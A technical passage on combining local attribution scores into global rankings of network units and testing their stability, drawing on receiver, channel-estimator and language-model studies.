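Amoukou and Brunel object that Shapley values can credit a variable on an example where the model doesn't use it. Suppose the output equals unit 1 when unit 2 is positive, and 0 otherwise. On one example, unit 1 is 4 and unit 2 is negative, so the output is 0 whatever the value of unit 1. If unit 1 averages 0 over the dataset and unit 2 is positive half the time, restoring unit 1 first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and restoring it second changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives unit 1 a score of 1 and unit 2 a score of −1.

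These scores are reasonable as a comparison with typical examples, because unit 1 would have raised the output if unit 2 had been positive. But they don't describe what the network computed on this example. This mismatch can happen in any ReLU network, because different units are active on different inputs.

### The effect of a rising quantity

The target quantity doesn't appear in any of these formulas. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, bring it in by combining a linear probe with a derivative. For the SNR, the method would work as follows:

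1. Record a layer's activations $a$ on many signals and fit the SNR by least squares as $v \cdot a$ plus a constant. The weights $v$ are the regression concept vector.
2. For each signal, compute the derivative of the output measure along that vector, $S_i = \nabla_a c(x_i) \cdot v$. A positive value means that moving the activations toward a higher predicted SNR would raise the output measure.
3. Combine the values of $S_i$ over all signals.

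An earlier method, TCAV, was made for concepts that are either present or absent. Its global score is the share of examples with a positive derivative, which ignores the size of the derivative. Graziani and colleagues proposed a different score:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

Here $R^2$ comes from the regression, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives. They then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value to bring them between −1 and 1.

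They tested the method on a network that detects tumors in small patches of breast tissue. The quantities were six measurements of the cell nuclei, such as area and texture contrast. More contrast moved the output toward "tumor" in 75% of the patches, with a $Br$ of 0.25. Higher values of a texture measure called correlation moved it away from "tumor" in about 90% of the patches, with a $Br$ of −1. For a shape measure called the Euler coefficient, the regression was so unstable that the vector was effectively random. Over 30 repetitions, the TCAV score for this measure still differed from chance (p = 0.01), while $Br$ did not (p = 1.0).

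$Br$ handles poor regressions well because it includes $R^2$, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect. Doubling every derivative doubles both $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$, so the score stays the same. With equal $R^2$, derivatives of 0.010 ± 0.001 would score five times as high as derivatives of 5 ± 2.5. The mean derivative is therefore worth reporting too. Dividing $v$ by its squared length turns that mean into the change in output per decibel of predicted SNR.

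A regression vector can also differ from the direction in which the activations move when the SNR changes. Suppose channel 1 contains the SNR plus a disturbance $d$, and channel 2 contains only $d$. The best prediction of the SNR is channel 1 minus channel 2, so $v = (1, -1)$. If the output is channel 2, it doesn't depend on the SNR, yet its derivative along $v$ is −1. Using pairs of signals that differ only in noise level avoids this error, because the average difference between their activations would point along channel 1 alone, and the output's derivative in that direction is 0.

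The derivative $S_i$ describes a whole layer, but it is a sum with one term per activation. Adding up the terms for one channel gives that channel a local score, which a researcher can combine across signals like any other attribution.

### One set of scores, several rankings

Suppose three channels make the following contributions to the confidence of the soft bits on four signals:

| Channel | 20 dB | 20 dB | −5 dB | −5 dB |
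|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Five common rules order the channels in four different ways:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 2 | 3 | C, B, A |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |
| Median absolute value | 4 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Root mean square | 4 | 2 | 6 | C, A, B |
| Average rank by size | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | A, B, C |

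The signed mean does worst at finding a channel that responds to noise. Channel A raises confidence on clean signals and lowers it on noisy ones, as a useful noise estimate should. But these contributions cancel in the mean, so channel A ranks last. Channel B ranks higher even though it adds the same amount of confidence at every SNR.

The mean absolute value prevents cancellation, but the channels' scores no longer add up to their combined contribution. The signed means add up to 5, the average combined contribution of the three channels, while the mean absolute values add up to 9, which doesn't correspond to any change in the output. Noise in the scores also doesn't average out. If a channel contributes nothing but each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1, the signed mean approaches 0 as the number of examples grows, while the mean absolute value approaches 0.80.

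The median ignores channel C because C contributes to only one signal in four. This helps if the 12 is a mistake, but not if C is the only channel that handles a rare and difficult condition. The root mean square has the opposite bias and puts C first.

To average ranks, the researcher orders the channels by the size of their contributions within each example, then averages each channel's positions. This stops a few examples with very large outputs from dominating the ranking. It also discards how much the contributions differ in size, so channel C would have the same average rank if its largest contribution were 4.1 instead of 12.

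The choice between signed and absolute values also comes up within a single example. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (Papry, Spinnato and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that use a history of link measurements and weather data to predict whether a radio link will fail the next day. For each input feature, the framework adds up either the Shapley values or their absolute values over time, then averages the sums over examples. Features with averages close to zero are candidates for removal. With signed sums, these would include a feature like channel A.

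The weather data contributed little, and a model with half as many parameters predicted failures better than the original. This supports the removal in that case, even if the rule has weaknesses. The choice between signed and absolute totals also applies when summing over positions in a convolutional channel. If half of a map contributes +1 per cell and the other half −1, the signed total over DeepRx's grid is 0, but the absolute total is 2,688.

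A rarely active channel's score depends on whether it is averaged over all signals or only those that activate the channel. A channel that is active on 10 of 1,000 signals and contributes 12 each time averages 0.12 over all signals but 12 over those that activate it. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) describe a similar problem with words in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. Adding up a word's scores over many documents could give common words such as "the" a high total from noise alone, while dividing by the number of occurrences favored words that appear only once. Reporting how often a channel is active, along with its average when active, avoids having to choose one average.

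Some averages give certain examples more weight. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, explain a prediction by averaging the attributions of the training examples that most influenced it, weighted by their influence. They tested what share of the features used by a separate decision tree the method recovered. For one network with ReLUs, weighting raised the share recovered by Shapley values from 76% to 82% on one dataset but lowered it from 78% to 75% on another. The decision tree may rely on different features from the network, so the test partly measures how similar the two models are.

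### Averaging within groups of examples

For a continuous target quantity, a good compromise is to take signed averages within narrow bins of the quantity. In the example, A averages 4 at 20 dB and −4 at −5 dB, B averages 2 at both, and C averages 0 and 6. These numbers show how each channel's effect changes with the SNR. If a single score is necessary, the researcher can average the absolute values of the bin means:

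$$G_u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} \left|\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i \in b} s_u(i)\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of bins and $N_b$ is the number of examples in bin $b$. Opposite effects at different noise levels no longer cancel, but random errors within a bin still mostly cancel. With 1,000 signals per bin, the useless channel with random errors of size 1 would score about 0.025 instead of 0.80. Each bin also counts equally, regardless of how many signals it contains, so the ranking depends less on the mix of SNRs in the dataset.

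Lundstrom and colleagues trained an image classifier on 1,132 photographs from a Mars rover, sorted into five classes such as distant landscapes, drill holes and the sun. One highly ranked neuron raised the score for the correct class on pictures of distant landscapes but lowered it on pictures of the sun. When they listed the top 5% of neurons for each class separately, most of these neurons appeared on only one list. A single ranking would not show which classes each neuron matters for.

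For their overall ranking, they attributed the loss instead of a class score. Raising the probability of the correct class from 50% to 51% lowers the cross-entropy by 0.020, but raising it from 95% to 96% lowers it by only 0.010. A neuron therefore gets more credit for the same increase in probability when the starting probability is lower. For each example, the integrated gradients scores sum to the difference in loss between the real activations and the zero baseline, so the neurons' average scores sum to the average difference.

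When the relevant groups of examples aren't known in advance, you can look for them by clustering. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which does this. GAM divides the absolute value of each attribution by the sum of the absolute values for that example, so that every example's scores add up to 1. It then measures how much the feature rankings differ between each pair of examples, and groups the examples using K-medoids, a clustering algorithm that represents each group by its most central member. This produces several global rankings, each with the share of examples it describes.

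The test of GAM used synthetic data with two features. In half of the examples, only feature A predicted the label, and in the other half, only feature B did. GAM divided 2,000 test examples into groups of 953 and 1,047, with a weight of 0.93 on A in one group and 0.95 on B in the other. When A was the predictive feature in 75% of the examples, GAM put 72% of the examples in its group for A. This test was easy because the features ranged from 0 to 2 in one half and from 3 to 5 in the other.

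The measure of distance between rankings has a flaw that matters for sparse units. In one of GAM's two options, a weighted version of Kendall's tau, the distance between attributions $\pi$ and $\sigma$ is

$$\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \, I_{ij}, \qquad w_i = \pi_i \sigma_i$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the two attributions rank features $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one example puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two features, and another reverses them. Both $w_i$ are 0.09 and the distance is 0.008. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, also reversed, the distance is 0.058, about seven times as large, although the disagreement is much milder. If two examples rely entirely on different features, the distance is 0.

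The same thing happens with channels A, B and C. C has no weight in the first three signals, so their distance to the fourth is 0, even though C dominates the fourth. GAM's other option, based on Spearman's rho, gives a distance of 0.19 in this case, but it also gives a larger distance for the reversal of 0.6 and 0.4 than for the reversal of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding up the absolute differences between the weights would avoid this problem, since the distance would be 1.6 for the 0.9/0.1 reversal and 0.4 for the 0.6/0.4 reversal.

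Amoukou and Brunel also cluster examples by their scores, but use the loss-based score $\Delta_j$, so each group's average is the change in prediction quality within that group. In a receiver, a researcher could cluster signals by how much the loss rises when each channel is ablated, then check whether the groups correspond to ranges of SNR, speed or delay spread.

### A third of the signals, most of the error

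The receiver study averages squared errors, which can't cancel, but the largest errors still account for most of the mean. Tuononen and colleagues calculated how much each test signal contributed to the global scores of the B1-PRE channels. For a typical channel, the 1,000 largest errors, about 31% of the test data, made up over 80% of the total, and the largest single error made up around 1%.

Squaring alone explains most of this. If the errors followed the same Gaussian distribution for every signal, the largest 31% of the squared errors would account for about 79% of the total. The largest error is better evidence that some signals are unusual. Among about 3,200 Gaussian errors, the largest would typically make up 0.4% of the squared total, less than half the share Tuononen and colleagues observed.

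Whatever its cause, the skew makes the ranking mostly reflect how well each probe does on the signals where its errors are largest. If the largest 31% of squared errors make up 80% of the total, they average 2.6 times the overall mean, while the others average 0.29 times. Halving the squared errors on the easier 69% of signals would then lower a channel's global score by 10%, as would reducing those on the harder 31% by only an eighth.

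Removing the largest error changes a channel's mean by only about 1%, so no single signal can explain why channels 46 and 57 scored so poorly. The other channels' scores are closer together, and a few dozen difficult signals could change their order. Ranking the channels by median squared error as well would show whether this happens. If a channel ranks well by the median but poorly by the mean, its probe usually works but sometimes fails badly.

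The SNR at which large errors occur also matters. Suppose one channel has a mean squared error of 1 dB² everywhere except between 20 and 25 dB, where it has 15 dB². Another channel has 3 dB² at every SNR. Both average 3 dB² over the full 35 dB range, but an engineer who cares about weak signals would prefer the first channel.

If every channel has large errors on the same signals, the cause may be the signals themselves or errors in their SNR labels, such as those caused by fading. Comparing the channels on each signal separately, by rank or by difference in error, removes much of this shared effect. Tuononen and colleagues suggest studying the most influential signals in their own right.

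### Scoring the filters of a channel estimator

REACH is a recent attempt by Ngorima and colleagues to use local attributions to shrink a neural network that estimates the radio channel between vehicles. The network has five residual blocks, each with 256 filters per layer. They trained it on three simulated road environments and tested it on those and three others.

Their local score is the absolute value of gradient times activation, taken at the end of each block's main path, before the skip connection joins it. They average it over $L = 52$ subcarriers and $B = 500$ transmissions:

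$$R_f = \frac{1}{BL}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|A_{n,f,l}\right| \left|\frac{\partial c}{\partial A_{n,f,l}}\right|$$

Here $A_{n,f,l}$ is the value of filter $f$ at subcarrier $l$ in transmission $n$. The output measure $c$ is the sum of the squared values in the channel estimate. Computing $c$ does not require the true channel, but the resulting score measures a filter's effect on the size of the estimate, not on its accuracy.

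Ngorima and colleagues call a filter universal if its score is in the top quarter of its block in all six environments, and redundant if it is in the bottom quarter in all six. They call the rest environment-specific. Of the 1,280 filters, 23.8% were universal, 58.0% environment-specific and 18.1% redundant. The scores were almost the same across environments, with an average correlation of 0.996. Ngorima and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network uses one set of filters in every environment, which would help explain why it works on unfamiliar roads.

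The percentages are weak evidence of how many filters the network needs. If all six environments produced the same ranking, this method would label 25% of the filters universal and 25% redundant, even in a network where every filter was essential. The label "environment-specific" is also misleading, because it includes filters that rank in the middle in every environment. The high correlation is more informative, but some of it may come from filters whose activations are always large. Scores from an untrained copy of the network would help show how much.

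The redundant share suggested that about 210 filters per layer would be enough. Ngorima and colleagues trained networks of this and smaller widths, with five random initializations each, and measured how much the estimation error rose at an SNR of 20 dB:

| Filters per layer | Parameters removed | Rise in error (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 32.3% | 0.16 ± 0.45 |
| 192 | 43.2% | 0.41 ± 0.34 |
| 160 | 60.2% | 0.58 ± 0.36 |
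| 128 | 74.3% | 1.28 ± 0.30 |
| 96 | 85.2% | 2.06 ± 0.18 |

The network clearly had spare capacity, and error rose about as little in the unfamiliar environments as in the familiar ones. But these results don't test the ranking of individual filters. Ngorima and colleagues trained each smaller network from scratch, so they never removed the low-ranked filters or kept the high-ranked ones. They used the ranking only as a guide to width, and they could have tried the same widths without it. A direct test would be to ablate the lowest-ranked filters in the original network and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets.

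They tested their ranking of the inputs more directly. Of the 5,200 input values, 1,020 were in the top quarter in every environment for at least one SNR. A network trained on only these values stayed within 2 to 4 dB of the original at SNRs up to 25 dB. However, 400 of the 1,020 were pilots, which an engineer would keep anyway, and they did not compare the result with 1,020 values chosen at random or evenly spaced.

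Averaging the input scores over noise levels can also hide how they change with the SNR. Pilots make up 7.7% of the input, but their share of the total score fell from 35% to 8% as the SNR rose and the estimates from ordinary data symbols became more reliable. Ngorima and colleagues did not determine what the filters themselves encode, and suggest using probes or ablations to find out.

### Adding direction and uncertainty

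A ranking by mean absolute contribution doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, give a short proof that importance and direction can differ completely. Take a model with two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - 1 + x_2$$

Because the model is a sum of separate terms, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1^2 - 1$ and that of $x_2$ is $x_2$. Their mean absolute values are 0.97 and 0.80, so $x_1$ ranks first. But a linear regression of the output on both inputs gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0, because positive and negative values of $x_1$ have the same effect.

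Kim and colleagues therefore extend the ranking into a table. They select the most important features by mean absolute Shapley value, then fit a linear regression to the model's output. For each feature, the table lists its importance, its regression coefficient and a confidence interval. It also includes the regression's $R^2$, which they call fidelity, and a measure of how much the coefficients change when they resample the examples.

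On data from a power plant, the regression had a fidelity of 0.98, and every selected feature had a clear direction. On bike-rental data, the fidelity was only 0.40, and 36% of the selected features had confidence intervals that included zero. A ranking alone would not have shown this difference. But the intervals don't account for the earlier selection of features, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

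For a receiver, regressing each channel's contribution on the SNR would make sense. In the example with channels A, B and C, A's contribution rises by 0.32 per decibel and B's doesn't change. C's falls by 0.24 per decibel, but this estimate depends on a single signal, so its confidence interval would be very wide. The slope identifies A as the channel that adjusts confidence to the noise.

The importance scores need confidence intervals too. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that researchers often report mean absolute Shapley values but had no valid way to compute confidence intervals for them. Errors in the estimated scores bias the average, as with the useless channel that scores 0.80. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual formulas for uncertainty fail. Their method replaces the corner with a smooth curve and subtracts an estimate of the bias. The mean squared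 Shapley value has no corner and is easier to handle. They developed the method for input variables and the true relationship in the data, so applying it to hidden units would take further work.

Intervals based on a sample of examples also leave out variation between training runs. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the Shapley values of separate test patients as independent observations, which makes statistical tests simple, but warns that these tests hold only for the one trained model. In a receiver, 40,000 signals could give a very precise estimate of channel 20's average contribution, but the channel might do something else if the receiver were retrained from a different initialization.

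## Testing whether a ranking is stable

The ranking of the units can change with the signals used for scoring, the probes' random starting weights, the attribution method or how the studied network was trained. Varying one of these at a time helps identify the cause, which determines the remedy. For example, more test signals won't help if the ranking depends on the probes' starting weights.

| What varies | How to test it | What stays fixed |
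|---|---|---|
| Scored examples | Resample the test signals and combine the local scores again | Receiver and probes |
| Probe's training data | Train the probes on different signals | Receiver, test signals and probe seed |
| Probe's seed | Retrain the probes from new random weights | Receiver and all signals |
| Attribution method or reference input | Recompute the scores with a different method or reference | Receiver and signals |
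| Training of the studied network | Train new receivers and repeat the whole procedure | Architecture, training recipe and test signals |

Resampling the test signals takes seconds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Using a new probe seed for B1-PRE requires training 64 new probes, and using a new receiver requires training that receiver and another 64 probes.

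Cross-validation changes the probe's training data and the test signals together. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the spread across folds understates how much the scores would vary with entirely new data.

Averaging over more seeds reduces the variation they cause, but changing the attribution method can change what the score measures. Integrated gradients, for example, compares each activation with a reference. Suppose the output is the sum of two channels. Channel A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and channel B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With zero as the reference, their average contributions are 3 and 1, so A ranks first. With each channel's own mean as the reference, the average sizes of their contributions are 0.16 and 0.40, so B ranks first. Both rankings would be perfectly repeatable. *Causal Integrated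 Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes expected gradients, a variant that averages over many references, but someone still has to choose the set.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared three attribution methods on networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the input that a method rated most important changed the network's next choice at similar rates for all three methods; the rates differed by no more than 2 percentage points. But in networks with one type of encoder, plain gradients gave about 60% of the weight to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. When methods disagree like this, reporting each ranking separately is better than averaging them.

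### Measuring agreement

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_u$ is the difference between unit $u$'s two ranks, and there are $m$ units with no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_u d_u^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For two random rankings of $m$ channels, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, or 0.13 for 64 channels.

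Top-$k$ overlap compares only the best $k$ units in each ranking. If the two lists share $s$ units, the Jaccard index divides the shared units by all the units that appear on either list:

$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s}$$

Two random top-10 lists from 64 channels share $10 \times 10/64$, or about 1.6, channels on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.09. They share three or more channels 18% of the time, but five or more only 0.6% of the time.

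The two measures can disagree completely:

| Change to a ranking of 64 channels | Spearman | Shared top 10 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the top ten | 0.99 | 10 | 1 |
| Exchange the top ten with the next ten | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the two worst and shuffle the rest | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Shuffle everything | 0 | 1.6 | 0.09 |

Two rankings can have a Spearman correlation of 0.95 and still share none of their top 10 channels. An engineer who wants to monitor ten channels needs to know how much the top-10 lists overlap, while one who wants to prune the worst channels needs the overlap at the bottom of the rankings.

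The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores is a poor measure of ranking stability when a few channels have extreme scores. Suppose 62 channels have mean squared errors near 1 dB², with random differences of about 0.1 dB², and two have errors of 10 dB². Even if two runs agree only on those two channels, the Pearson correlation is above 0.99.

Small error bars aren't enough either, because what matters is their size relative to the differences between channels. If the channels' true scores have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and a new seed adds independent variation with variance $\sigma_w^2$, the expected correlation between the scores from two seeds is

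$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

If a new seed changes each score by about 0.1 dB² and the true scores also differ between units by about 0.1 dB², the correlation between the scores from two seeds is only 0.5. If the true scores differ by about 0.5 dB², the correlation is 0.96.

### Rank intervals and tied groups

A bootstrap interval shows how far a unit's rank could move with a different sample of test signals:

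1. Draw as many signals as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the noise levels of one signal together.
2. Recompute every channel's global score on this sample and rank the channels.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. For each channel, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

Each bootstrap resample should use the same signals for every channel, because a signal that is hard for one probe is often hard for the others. Suppose two channels have mean squared errors of 2.0 and 2.1 dB² on 3,200 signals, and the squared errors have a standard deviation of 4 dB². If the errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.1, and the order could easily be due to chance. If the squared errors have a correlation of 0.9 across signals, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the order is fairly clear.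 The bootstrap also accounts for the possibility that a few signals dominate the mean, as long as the test set contains enough such signals.

Many channels will still be too close to separate, and a strict order from 1 to 64 would be misleading. Suppose that only differences above 0.2 dB² are reliable:

| Channel | MSE (dB²) | Clearly better channels | Clearly worse channels | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
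| A | 1.00 | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 1.15 | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 1.30 | A | none | 2–4 |
| D | 1.45 | A, B | none | 3–4 |

No two neighbouring channels in the ranking differ reliably, but A is clearly better than D. Calling all four tied would hide this, so it is better to report each channel's possible ranks. Grouping channels as tied makes sense when each one differs reliably from every channel outside the group. If C and D had errors of 1.60 and 1.65, A and B would share ranks 1–2, and C and D would share ranks 3–4. With 64 channels there are 2,016 pairs, and if all the channels were equal, a 5% error rate per pair would wrongly separate about 100 of them, so the threshold should be stricter.

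Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to find how far down a ranking the order holds. They run an attribution method many times on the same example and estimate the distribution $p_u$ of each feature's scores. The distance between two distributions depends on their overlap:

$$d(p_u, p_v) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_u, p_v)}{\int \max(p_u, p_v)}$$

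The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which all pairs among the top $k$ features are at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues set this minimum distance to 0.9. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation, their formula implies that the means must differ by at least about 2.7 standard deviations.

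This requirement is strict because it concerns single runs. If two means differ by one standard deviation, the distance is only 0.55 and the pair fails. But after 50 runs of each, the difference between the averages is five times its standard error, so their order is almost certain. $k$-stability is the right measure for someone who will run the method once, while an interval for the average suits a ranking built from many runs.

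Conti and colleagues tested 50 runs on each of 50 examples from four datasets, including customer records and medical measurements. They ranked the input features of simple classifiers, but the calculation needs only repeated scores and would work for hidden units. They also checked whether the top features formed a group separate from the rest. With LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around one example, the top six features in the customer data formed a separate group for about 60% of examples, but the top four did for only about 30%. Looking for a natural gap in the ranking before choosing a cutoff is useful because a round number can split a group of nearly equal features.

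### Resampling the meaning of a neuron

Resampling can also test methods that give each neuron a verbal label, such as "signage". In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 bootstrap samples of the images, labelled each neuron again on every sample, and counted how often each neuron received its most common label.

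In ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, the most common label ranked first in an average of 79% of samples with the labeling method NetDissect and 67% with another method, CLIP-Dissect. Covering 90% of the samples took an average of 2.1 labels with NetDissect and 3.1 with CLIP-Dissect. The most common NetDissect label ranked first in 91% of samples in a vision transformer, but in only 28% in ConvNeXt, another convolutional network. A method that is stable on one architecture may therefore be unstable on a similar one.

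Yan and colleagues recommend reporting a set of labels that covers, say, 95 of the 100 samples, and they give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right one. The bound assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other label's by some margin $\Delta$. If similarity is the share of $n$ images on which the label and a binary version of the neuron agree, and there are $C$ candidates, their formulas give an error probability for one fresh dataset of at most

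$$p = 2C e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With 1,000 candidates and a margin of 0.05, $p$ is 0.7% for 10,000 images. For 5,000 images, $p$ is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

The step from one dataset to 100 bootstrap samples is weaker because the proof treats the samples as independent, but they all come from the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, all 100 samples can favor the same wrong label. The set is still useful for describing how much the label depends on the particular images. For rankings, a researcher could likewise report the smallest set of channels that contains the top-ranked channel in 95% of the bootstrap samples.

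### How many examples a ranking needs

Rankings from single examples can be very unstable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the neurons that sustain repetition in Google's Gemma 4 language models, which sometimes repeat themselves endlessly when asked for a long list. The researchers ranked neurons by gradient times activation on each of six captured outputs per model. Even when outputs came from the same prompt, their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.056 in one model and 0.122 in a larger one, and their top-100 lists had average overlaps of 0.097 and 0.205.

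If every capture shared one underlying order and differed only by independent noise, averaging would help. The expected correlation between two averages of $n$ captures each would be

$$r_n = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

Reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take about 150 captures for the first model and 65 for the second. These numbers are rough because the formula applies to scores, but the reported correlations are for ranks. The formula also fails if outputs repeat themselves for different reasons, in which case an average ranking might not describe any of them.

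Because the rankings were unstable, Lazaridis and colleagues used them only to suggest candidates, which they then tested by editing the network. In the first model, zeroing three selected neurons reduced repetitive outputs from 18 to 2 out of 96. This test used new random seeds and prompts that were mostly paraphrases of the original ones. None of five random edits of the same size did as well. An unstable ranking can still be useful for finding candidates, as long as other evidence supports the final choice.

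In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a ranking stabilizes as the number of scoring examples grows. They scored neurons in the language model Qwen3-4B by how strongly and consistently each one contributed to its layer's output while the model solved programming problems. They compared the top 1% of neurons in each layer from smaller sets of problems with the top 1% from all 378.

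| Problems used | Jaccard, MLP neurons | Jaccard, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The top 1% of an MLP layer is about 97 neurons, so a Jaccard index of 0.58 means that the lists share about 71 of them, and 0.92 means about 93. The overlap is inflated because each smaller set of problems was part of the full set. The 300 problems make up 79% of the data behind the reference ranking. Comparing two separate halves of the data would be a fairer test. The study also used only one random selection of problems.

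The overlap rose steadily, but the effect of removing the selected neurons did not. Wang and colleagues silenced the top MLP neurons, excluding those that also scored highly on general text. The damage was most specific to programming when they used all 378 problems, but its specificity rose and fell across smaller sets. The lists also depended on the subject. Only 8.5% of the MLP neurons on at least one of the programming, mathematics and general-text lists were on all three. In a receiver, a ranking that is stable for one type of radio channel might likewise change for another.

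Both studies examine transformers, whose layers have thousands of neurons, so their numbers don't apply to a convolutional layer with 64 channels. The receiver study also averages over thousands of signals, which should make its ranking much less sensitive to individual examples. Repeating Wang and colleagues' test on that ranking would take little compute, because the test needs only the stored local scores.

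### Why channel 57 has no counterpart

Retraining the receiver raises a different problem, because the numbering of the channels is arbitrary. Suppose a layer computes $W_1 x$, applies a ReLU $R$, and passes the result to weights $W_2$. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the channels. Since the ReLU acts on each channel separately,

$$W_2 P^{\top} R(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{\top} P\, R(W_1 x) = W_2 R(W_1 x)$$

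Reordering the channels, and the weights applied to them in the same way, leaves the network's output unchanged. For 64 channels there are about $10^{89}$ possible orders, and the random initial weights determine which one a network ends up with, so there is no reason to expect channel 57 in one trained receiver to match channel 57 in another.

The numbering of the B1-POST and B1-PRE channels in DeepRx is arbitrary. The B1-POST channels can be reordered within their block. The B1-PRE channels can be reordered too, but they also pass through the skip connection, so every layer that writes to or reads from that connection must use the new order.

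When comparing two receivers, it is better to match their channels by response than by number. Matching by number would give a Spearman correlation near 0 even if the receivers had learned exactly the same features. To match by response, the researcher runs both receivers on the same signals, correlates the feature maps of every channel in one with those of every channel in the other, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The researcher can then compare the SNR scores of the paired channels on signals not used for the matching.

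Channels can't be paired by their SNR scores, because matching the best with the best and the worst with the worst would make the rankings agree perfectly. Matching on signals with a wide range of SNRs has a milder version of this problem, because any two channels that respond to noise will be correlated. Matching at a fixed SNR avoids this. A trained receiver also needs to be compared with an untrained one, because the best of 64 possible partners will look fairly similar even by chance. Some channels may have no good partner, for example if one receiver splits a feature between two channels, so the share without a good partner is worth reporting.

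Comparing the distributions of scores is simpler because it requires no matching of channels. If nearly every retrained receiver has two or three B1-PRE channels with very little information about the SNR, that pattern comes from the architecture and its training, even though the indices of those channels change each time. Layers can be compared directly, because the architecture fixes their order.

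Inputs also keep their identity after retraining, so Afifi could measure agreement without matching them across copies. Afifi trained four copies of each of six route planners from different seeds and compared all pairs. The copies agreed on the most important location only 50% to 52% of the time, which is far above the 2% expected from random choices among 50 customers but too low to rely on one copy's answer. They agreed on the most important type of constraint 63% to 99% of the time. The higher figures may be weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because if one type dominates almost every decision, even unrelated explanations will usually agree on it.

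### Ten folds and ten seeds on the receiver

Tuononen and colleagues ran two stability checks, one with ten folds and one with ten seeds on a single fold. They plotted the average scores and standard deviations for layers and for the B1-PRE channels, and judged the spread reasonable both times. The folds support the claim that channels 46 and 57 are worse than the rest in this receiver, since the gap is large. They are weaker evidence for the order of the other 62 channels, because the gaps between those channels are much smaller and may not exceed the spread.

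The paper is unclear about what the ten seeds changed. The main text mentions only "the training process", while the appendix refers to retraining the performer model, which is the receiver. But the methods section confuses the performer with the explainer at one point, describing probes that read the explainer's activations, so the appendix may contain the same mistake.

If the seeds changed only the probes, the check shows that the scores don't depend much on a probe's initial weights. This would strengthen the result for channels 46 and 57, but only for the one receiver that Tuononen and colleagues trained.

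If the receiver was retrained, the layer results are more valuable than the paper suggests, because they would show that the ranking of layers recurs in receivers with different weights. An engineer needs to know this before relying on the ranking for a new model. The channel averages, however, would combine unrelated channels that happen to share a number.

The channel plot can help decide between these readings. If each retrained receiver had two weak channels in random positions, the chance that a second receiver would also have them at 46 and 57 is 1 in 2,016. Over ten receivers, about 17 of the 64 channel numbers would be weak at least once. If a weak channel's inverse error is a tenth of the usual value, a channel number that is weak in one receiver out of ten would have an inverse error with a standard deviation of about 30% of its mean. Low averages at 46 and 57, with small error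 bars elsewhere, would therefore point to retrained probes, unless all ten receivers started from the same initial weights.

A clear test would be to train five receivers from different initial weights and score their B1-PRE channels with the same kind of probe. This would take 320 probes, half as many as the original ten-fold ranking of that layer used.

### Stable and wrong

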